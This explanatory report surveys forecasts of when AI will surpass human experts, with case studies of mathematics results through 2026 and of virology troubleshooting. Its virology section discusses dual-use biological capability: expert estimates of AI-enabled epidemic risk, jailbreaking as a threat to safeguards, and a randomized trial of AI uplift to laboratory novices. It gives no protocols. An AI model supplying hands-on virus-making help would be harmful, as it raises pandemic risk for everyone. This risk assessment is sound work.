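# Forecasts of when AI will exceed human experts, first in single fields and then in most, 2025 to 2030

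## What it means to exceed human experts, and how such forecasts are made

Forecasters usually expect artificial intelligence (AI) to exceed human experts first in narrow domains, which are single fields or kinds of task such as chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. They expect it to do so later in broad capability, which is performance across most or all intellectual work. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies have predicted dates for both events, many of them between 2025 and 2030.

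The dates matter for human oversight, meaning people's ability to check, correct and stop what an AI system does. People can check AI work most easily when they could have done it themselves. Once a system is better than they are, they need another way to tell good work from bad, and researchers disagree about which kinds of checking will still be effective.

### Why single fields come first

Much of modern AI training works by trial and error. The system produces many answers, each answer gets a score, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This works best where data is plentiful and scoring is easy. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the answers. In the ideal task, people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many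 checks can run at once, the score tracks real quality closely, and it ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them.

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A new diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it helps a population takes years. People can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or test cases for a program.

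Wei supports the rule by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems) that researchers have proposed. But Wei also notes that a benchmark with slow or disputed scoring would struggle to become popular. The record therefore mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and it is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve at other tasks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) provide more direct evidence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers. These are first results, and the group plans to repeat the experiment with newer models.

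The time between AI exceeding experts in single fields and in most fields depends on transfer, or how far skill learned in one field carries over to others. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra raised the possibility that training on games, code and other simulated settings could make AI quick to learn in fields where data is scarce. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought that much of the learning would have to happen inside real organizations doing real tasks, which limits its speed, but agreed that such transfer was the thing to watch for. Strong transfer could let AI exceed experts in most fields soon after the first few, instead of having to master each one more or less separately.

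### How broad is broad?

The best-known attempt to set out the distinction is the grid in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which classifies AI systems by depth and breadth. Depth is rated against adults who have the relevant skill: "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Breadth is either narrow, covering a clearly scoped task, or general, covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, refers to the general category.

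On this grid, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is exceptional and narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is superhuman and narrow. In 2023 the paper rated the chatbots of the day "Emerging", the lowest broad level, and marked every higher broad level as not yet achieved. It didn't specify what share of tasks a system must master to count as broad, and offered only a guess that the share would be very high and probably short of 100%.

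*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to classifying systems as either "narrow" or "general", and proposed five levels of generality. Their objection seems right for these forecasts, because a system that beats experts at programming and mathematics but not at management or teaching fits neither category.

Another approach is to score breadth directly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human cognition into separate abilities and adds up the scores for a total from 0% to 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND. The test compares AI with a well-educated adult, so a system that scored 100% would not necessarily outperform specialists at their own work.

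### Four choices behind "exceeds experts"

Whether a system exceeds experts depends on the experts and tasks chosen, the cost and speed required, and whether the comparison uses a test or real work.

The expert baseline is the human performance that AI is compared with, and researchers set it at very different levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is hardly an expert baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at choosing AI experiments, sets a baseline near the high end. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, each with the same computing power and time, and the best attempt became the baseline.

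Many baselines are much vaguer. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that handle images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people taking the test. A baseline from a handful of people is also noisy, so under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. The tools people use matter too. Morris and colleagues point out that a fair comparison for a self-driving car is a driver with modern safety aids, since that is who would otherwise be on the road.

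The choice of tasks matters as much. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" but doesn't define "most" or specify which work counts. The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers use a harder target, high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition includes cost, which many others ignore.

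Test results can also overstate how well a system performs in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues judged the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" by the quality of its pictures but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write instructions that got the best out of it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A forecast of AGI by 2030 is therefore compatible with a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045.

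A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose a system called LeaseCheck flags risky clauses in commercial leases. On a test set of clean documents, it finds 88% of the risky clauses, taking ten minutes and costing $5 per lease.

| Choice | LeaseCheck passes | LeaseCheck fails |
|---|---|---|
| Which experts | Against typical lawyers, who find 80% in three hours | Against top specialists, who find 93% in three hours |
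| Which tasks | Finding risky clauses | Negotiating better ones, which it cannot do |
| Cost and speed | Against a top specialist with ten minutes, who finds 60% | Against the same specialist with three hours |
| Test or real work | On clean test leases, 88% against the typical lawyer's 80% | On live files full of scans and side letters, 70% against 78% |

Someone who forecast in 2024 that "AI will outperform lawyers at lease review by 2026" could accurately cite the middle column to claim success, and a critic could accurately cite the right-hand column to deny that the forecast came true.

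### Four ways of making a forecast

**Some forecasts extrapolate a trend.** The forecaster measures something that has grown steadily and assumes it will keep growing at the same rate. A common example is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Sarma and colleagues report that the 50% horizon on mostly software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and had reached nearly five hours by December 2025. Getting from five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or 21 months at that pace. But *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates the current doubling time at four to four and a half months. At four months, the same increase would take a year.

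The main weakness of extrapolating a trend is the assumption that it will continue, since the trend itself gives no warning of a breakthrough or a plateau. It may also be unclear which point on the trend line matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has relied heavily on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they and Halstead concede that they don't know what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

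One way to forecast AI progress is to survey AI researchers. They know the technology, and a large survey shows how far they disagree. But few have any record as forecasters, and many answer questions they have never thought hard about, so a change of wording can move the median answer by decades. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) gives an example. In a 2022 survey, researchers' median date for AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027, but the judges concluded that an AI had already reached that level in 2019.

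One way to forecast AI progress is to ask people who have forecast well before. Superforecasters are people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gives more weight to users who have been right before. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, in which the site's forecasts clearly beat a simple statistical rule, though by a smaller margin on the 56 questions about AI.

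People earn these records mostly on questions that close within months or a year or two, and skill on them may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Alexander describes one Metaculus question about general AI whose forecast stood at 2055, dropped to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared, climbed again, and then fell steeply in April 2022. Such questions also need criteria that a judge can apply, which tends to make the target narrower than what most people mean by AGI, and the forecast dates earlier as a result.

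Some forecasters model the causes of AI progress and calculate a date from them. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with the computing power of a human brain, then projected falling computing prices and rising budgets to find when someone could afford it. The median estimate was 2052.

A model has the advantage over a bare guess that its assumptions are visible. But people still have to choose the inputs, and the result can depend heavily on a few of them. Estimates of the brain's computing power, for example, differ by orders of magnitude. Two years later Cotra's own median was 2040, partly because of recent AI progress and partly because she had lowered the bar for success and corrected computing costs. Kokotajlo's model includes an estimate of how long a task AI must be able to complete, with 80% reliability, before an AI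 company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut that estimate from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This and some other changes moved the forecast for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Sarma and colleagues find that all the main forecasting methods now give earlier dates than before, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence because the methods are independent. But the methods are only partly independent, because modellers use trends as inputs to their models, and survey respondents and Metaculus users read the same news about AI releases.

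### Reading a forecast

A careful forecast is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% across the possible dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 22% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 6% in 2030. Another 28% is spread over 2031 to 2040, and the last 20% covers anything later, including never. The most likely year, called the mode, is 2027. The median is the date by which the total chance reaches 50%. That total is 46% at the end of 2029 and 52% at the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030, three years after the mode.

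The median date in an AI forecast is normally later than the most likely year. The event can't happen earlier than today, but it could happen very late, and the long tail of late dates makes the median later without changing the most likely year. If there is any chance that the event never happens, the average date isn't finite, which is one reason to quote medians. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, caused confusion about this. Co-author Eli Lifland explained on the podcast AXRP (episode *50*, 2026) that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as at or close to the most likely year, while lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication.

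In surveys, "median" can also mean the middle answer in a group. If the group median is 2047, some members may still expect the event in 2030 and others in 2100.

Some forecasts are conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. An unconditional forecast must also account for the chance of a slowdown. In a made-up example, if the chance of arrival by some date is 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the unconditional chance of arrival is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10%, or 55%.

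If governments or companies do slow AI down, the conditional forecast becomes void rather than disproved. This is fair, but it leaves room for argument later unless the forecaster says beforehand what counts as "substantial". Sarma and colleagues still want more conditional forecasts, because a policymaker needs to know how a decision would change the odds.

The usual way to grade a probability once a question has closed is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain actuarial exam by the end of the year, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

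Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Lower is better, and a forecaster who believes 80% can expect 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by saying so, but 0.20 by claiming certainty. A single score means little, since an event forecast at 80% should fail to happen one time in five, so graders average over many questions. That is feasible for exams and benchmarks in single fields, where questions are settled every year. A forecast of broad capability by 2030 can't be scored until the event happens or 2030 ends.

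## Mathematics, where AI arrived years before the forecasts

Mathematics has the longest record of AI forecasts that can already be checked against what happened. Between 2021 and 2025, several groups estimated when AI would reach a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad, do well on research-level tests and solve famous open problems. By November 2026, AI had done all three, mostly years earlier than the groups expected.

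### The 2022 tournament and the olympiad

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a contest in forecasting threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Participants worked through four stages of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute later compared the forecasts with events on the 38 of 172 questions that had settled by mid-2025.

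One question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary school students in which about one contestant in twelve wins gold. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the domain experts 8.6%. Treating each group's figure as a single forecast gives Brier scores of (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 for the superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible score.

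A single miss is weak evidence, but both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores language models later reached on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
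| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four misses aren't independent, since the same rapid improvement in language models caused all of them. Still, the forecasters had some warning. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes an earlier exercise in which, in 2021, paid forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks. Progress on MATH was much faster than they expected. They expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, and it reached 68%. That result arrived just as the XPT was starting, and its participants went on to underestimate progress on the same two benchmarks.

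The superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule.

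The tournament's forecasters also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, a question about broad capability that remains open. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the experts at 9%. Their record on AI benchmarks is a reason to treat both numbers as too low, but four narrow results aren't enough to show by how much.

### Famous open problems

Olympiad gold is a modest baseline for expert performance. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the winning systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind as matching the world's best high schoolers. Solving problems that professional mathematicians have failed to solve is a much higher baseline. The best known of these are the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them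 before 2026.

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, included a similar question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered this round between August 18 and September 15, 2025, within weeks of the olympiad result. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that they gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. These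 forecasts imply a median in the 2030s, far earlier than 2054. Some of the difference may be because substantial help also counts. If the organizers accept the 2026 results as settling the question, the 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.

Few people made better forecasts. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with predicting this kind of progress in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

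### FrontierMath

The research organization Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because models were scoring too well on older mathematics benchmarks. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for it, each with an answer that a computer can check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). At first, the leading models solved no more than about 2% of the problems.

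Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best AI score on the benchmark would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected slower progress. According to Aigazine, only 23% of its experts expected AI to have solved the benchmark by 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, higher than the 32% Todd had forecast for the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

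The 94% needs an adjustment because Epoch AI changed the test in June 2026. It fixed errors affecting 42% of the problems, correcting most of those problems and removing a few. Correct solutions count as failures when the answer key is wrong, so a very high score may have been impossible on the version that the 2025 forecasts were about. The corrections can't explain the 40%, though, because models reached it on the uncorrected version.

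Another group forecast that number almost exactly. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The best score was 2% when forecasting began, then jumped to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model. Forecasters who took that jump seriously had to assume only modest further progress to reach 40%. So the other forecasts didn't have to be late, at least those made one year ahead.

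Epoch AI had also added a harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers spent weeks on short research projects and condensed each into one checkable problem. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems that remained after the corrections and solved the last one that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

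### Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the velocity grows without limit. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that singularities can form in finite time, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a vortex spirals inward, spinning faster as its core shrinks. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements as a solution, and OpenAI's system proved the two in which smoothness fails.

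On September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the Navier-Stokes proof in about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars in computing. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step, took another 17 hours.

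The extent of the human contribution is in dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster said that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute affects who gets credit and whether AI can be said to have found the idea alone, but it matters less for the LEAP forecast, which required only substantial help from AI.

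The Clay Institute has not yet ruled on the prize, which OpenAI says it won't claim. The institute will not validate the solution for at least two years, and will consider whether the solution depends crucially on earlier findings, according to Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026). The wait follows from the prize rules and doesn't indicate whether the proof is correct.

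On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 further open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Most results took about three hours of ordinary computing each, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000.

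One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places them on its center line. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver of the strip that narrows toward nothing farther up. The OpenAI paper ruled them out in an eighth of the strip's width on each side.

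Six weeks later, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with internal Claude models. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. Mathematicians confirmed it by the next day anyway, because they could divide the job into four checks, set out in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. The formal statement has to express the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
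2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared the statement in the proof with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The reasoning has to be valid. Several independent checking programs accepted it, and two of these come with their own mathematical proof that they can't accept a false one.

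*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes a proof with 175,187 modules, whose main theorems rest on only Lean's three standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, an AI tool from the company whose model had found the proof. That connection is less of a concern because ordinary programs, not Claude Code, produced the verdicts, and other people obtained the same ones.

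A proof can be correct before people understand it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects that reaching rigorous human understanding will be arduous. The prize rules require a proof to be broadly accepted as well as correct, and the institute does not want to rush its evaluation. None of the forecasts above required human understanding, so they were settled sooner than the prizes will be.

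### Why the forecasts were late

Todd gives three reasons for having been too slow, and they seem to apply to others as well.

One mistake is to measure progress on a benchmark in percentage points. Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped, or logistic, curve between 0% and 100%, rising slowly near the bottom, fast in the middle and slowly again near the top. In the early part of the curve, steady progress looks like repeated doubling, so going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who reads the first gain as two percentage points will expect the same progress to raise a score of 10% only to 12%. A score above 50% can't double, so it is better to track the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor each month.

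Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the curve used to extrapolate them. The best score was 2% in November 2024 and 40.7% about 14 months later, at the end of 2025. A straight line through those two points reaches 63% at the start of September 2026. A logistic curve instead assumes that the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved, grow at a constant rate. The odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69, a 34-fold increase, which means they doubled about every 2.8 months. Eight more months at that rate take the odds to 5.1, or a score of 84%. The actual score was 94%, so the linear estimate was 31 points too low and the logistic estimate 10 points too low. Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, and the corrected answer key probably accounts for some of the logistic estimate's error.

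Another reason is that forecasters had to choose which trend to extend. AI progress sped up in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable with only a few months of data, but the faster trend continued. The simple rule that beat the XPT's participants doesn't solve this problem, because a forecaster still has to choose where the trend begins.

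Todd's third reason was that he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making new discoveries. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027. This reasoning misled him even though the gap was real. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, all still open in August 2026. Each system had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, with no human guidance and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had just scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved two, and the other four systems solved none.

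Adamczewski and Bloom built the test partly to answer a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that "successes are announced and failures are not". OpenAI's October release does give the number of attempts, which Leech and colleagues report as about 4,000 problems. The 372 problems it reported on are about 9% of those, and the ones OpenAI counts as fully solved are about 6%.

Even with a low success rate, AI could solve at least one famous problem, which was all the forecasting questions required. If a system has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 hard problems, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. OpenAI also raised the odds on the problems it cared about most by using a stronger model and spending millions of dollars on them instead of $300.

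Some discoveries may also have needed less originality than people assumed. The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari nonetheless called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. If famous problems can be solved by combining known techniques in new ways, a system that has absorbed most of the literature and can try thousands of combinations has an advantage no individual mathematician can match.

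### Is mathematics typical?

Mathematics is close to ideal for training AI because a computer can check a Lean proof without human judgment. After training, the same checker can discard failed attempts, so even a 9% success rate is valuable and gives OpenAI hundreds of results. That rate would be nearly useless in a field where no one can easily separate the good attempts from the bad.

Evidence from within mathematics fits this explanation. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems for which its organizers already had solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the answers for correctness, exposition and citation of earlier work. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36, but only four of its ten answers had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system built on Astra, solved nine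 for $1,888, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition. The test was small, and citations had improved since the previous round, but the systems were weakest at exposition and citation, which a proof checker can't grade.

Comparisons with other fields are less clear. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scores 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. That six-point gap is larger than the four-point gap between Astra and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the overall index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 for software engineering, so Astra's relative strength in mathematics partly reflects OpenAI's priorities. Because computers can also test programs automatically, this comparison can't show how AI does on work that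 is hard to check.

The survey with the accurate FrontierMath forecast also covered four other benchmarks, with mixed results. The median forecast was too low for cybersecurity competition tasks (62% against a result of 82%) and simple computer use (60% against 72.6%), nearly exact for open-ended machine learning problems, and too high for fixing real software bugs (88% against 80.9%). All of these forecasts looked about a year ahead, and none missed by more than 20 points. The 28-year miss came from a question that asked researchers to guess decades ahead about a single breakthrough.

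## Virology troubleshooting, expected after 2030 and reached in 2025

Virology troubleshooting means working out why an experiment with viruses went wrong and what to try next. As in mathematics, AI reached expert level years before forecasters expected. But a computer can't check the answers, so a test has to rely on answers that experts agree on. The skill is dual-use, since advice that helps a vaccine researcher could also help someone trying to cause an outbreak. Forecasters therefore estimated both when AI would reach expert level and how much danger it would add.

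### How the test compares AI with virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organization. Ordinary biology exams mostly test facts that people can look up, whereas virologists learn much of their practical skill from colleagues. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search and excluded material it considered too hazardous, leaving 322 questions, about two-thirds of which include an image.

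SecureBio set the expert baseline by giving virologists questions matched to the areas they had named as their strengths, and they still averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test in April 2025, and it beat 94% of the virologists on the questions that each had answered. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models and also found that o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only questions.

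The experts scored low partly because of how the test defines a correct answer. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and a single virologist often gives a different answer. o3 was therefore better than most individual experts at identifying the expert consensus. According to SecureBio, the models have learned from the writings of many specialists and in effect pool their opinions. The test can't show whether a model's answers are more accurate than the consensus. In a few cases AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and SecureBio is now considering how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer reliable.

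### A forecast that was wrong about the present

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. A team should be harder to beat than an individual virologist, because its members can correct one another and cover more specialties. The median respondent expected AI to outperform the best team only after 2030.

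The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested real teams and found that o3 already matched the top one, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The model had reached the threshold within months of the survey.

The forecasters were wrong partly because they didn't know what AI could already do. The first model to beat the median individual virologist, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, but SecureBio discovered this only when it tested older models later, and was surprised. Forecasters who knew that AI was already ahead of the typical virologist would probably have expected it to match a team of virologists sooner. The AI researchers asked about poker in 2022 had made a similar mistake. When a benchmark is new, quickly testing existing models may improve a forecast more than thinking further about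 future ones.

### What the experts thought it would mean for risk

The survey also asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Respondents first gave a baseline estimate, then revised it under several assumptions about AI. The median answers from the experts were:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
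| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza assumption, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse) and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these safeguards would remove most of the added risk in the influenza scenario, lowering the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. The 0.4% doesn't apply to the VCT scenario, where the estimate was 1.5%.

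These estimates are too rough for small differences to matter. Half of non-experts being able to make a live virus would seem much more dangerous than a high test score, yet its median risk estimate was slightly lower.

In a later survey, begun after o3 had reached the VCT threshold, the institute asked 77 experts and superforecasters a similar question about 2028. Their median was 0.3%, lower than the 1.5% that experts had forecast if the threshold were reached, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is loose because the respondents were a different group and some may not have known about the test result. Still, the actual result seems to have alarmed people less than the hypothetical one did.

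### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's abilities in biology, tested more directly whether AI adds to the danger. It ran a randomized trial to see what people could do with AI's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks in a real laboratory. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and participants could not ask other people for help. The scientists who assessed the work did not know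 which group it came from.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which together represent the skills needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, different results for one or two people could have reversed the order.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, although this fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes the possibility that AI made people less successful.

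The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Active Site designed it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial also did not test whether a novice could make a virus alone, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory with all the materials they needed, and they worked on separate tasks without having to combine them into one project.

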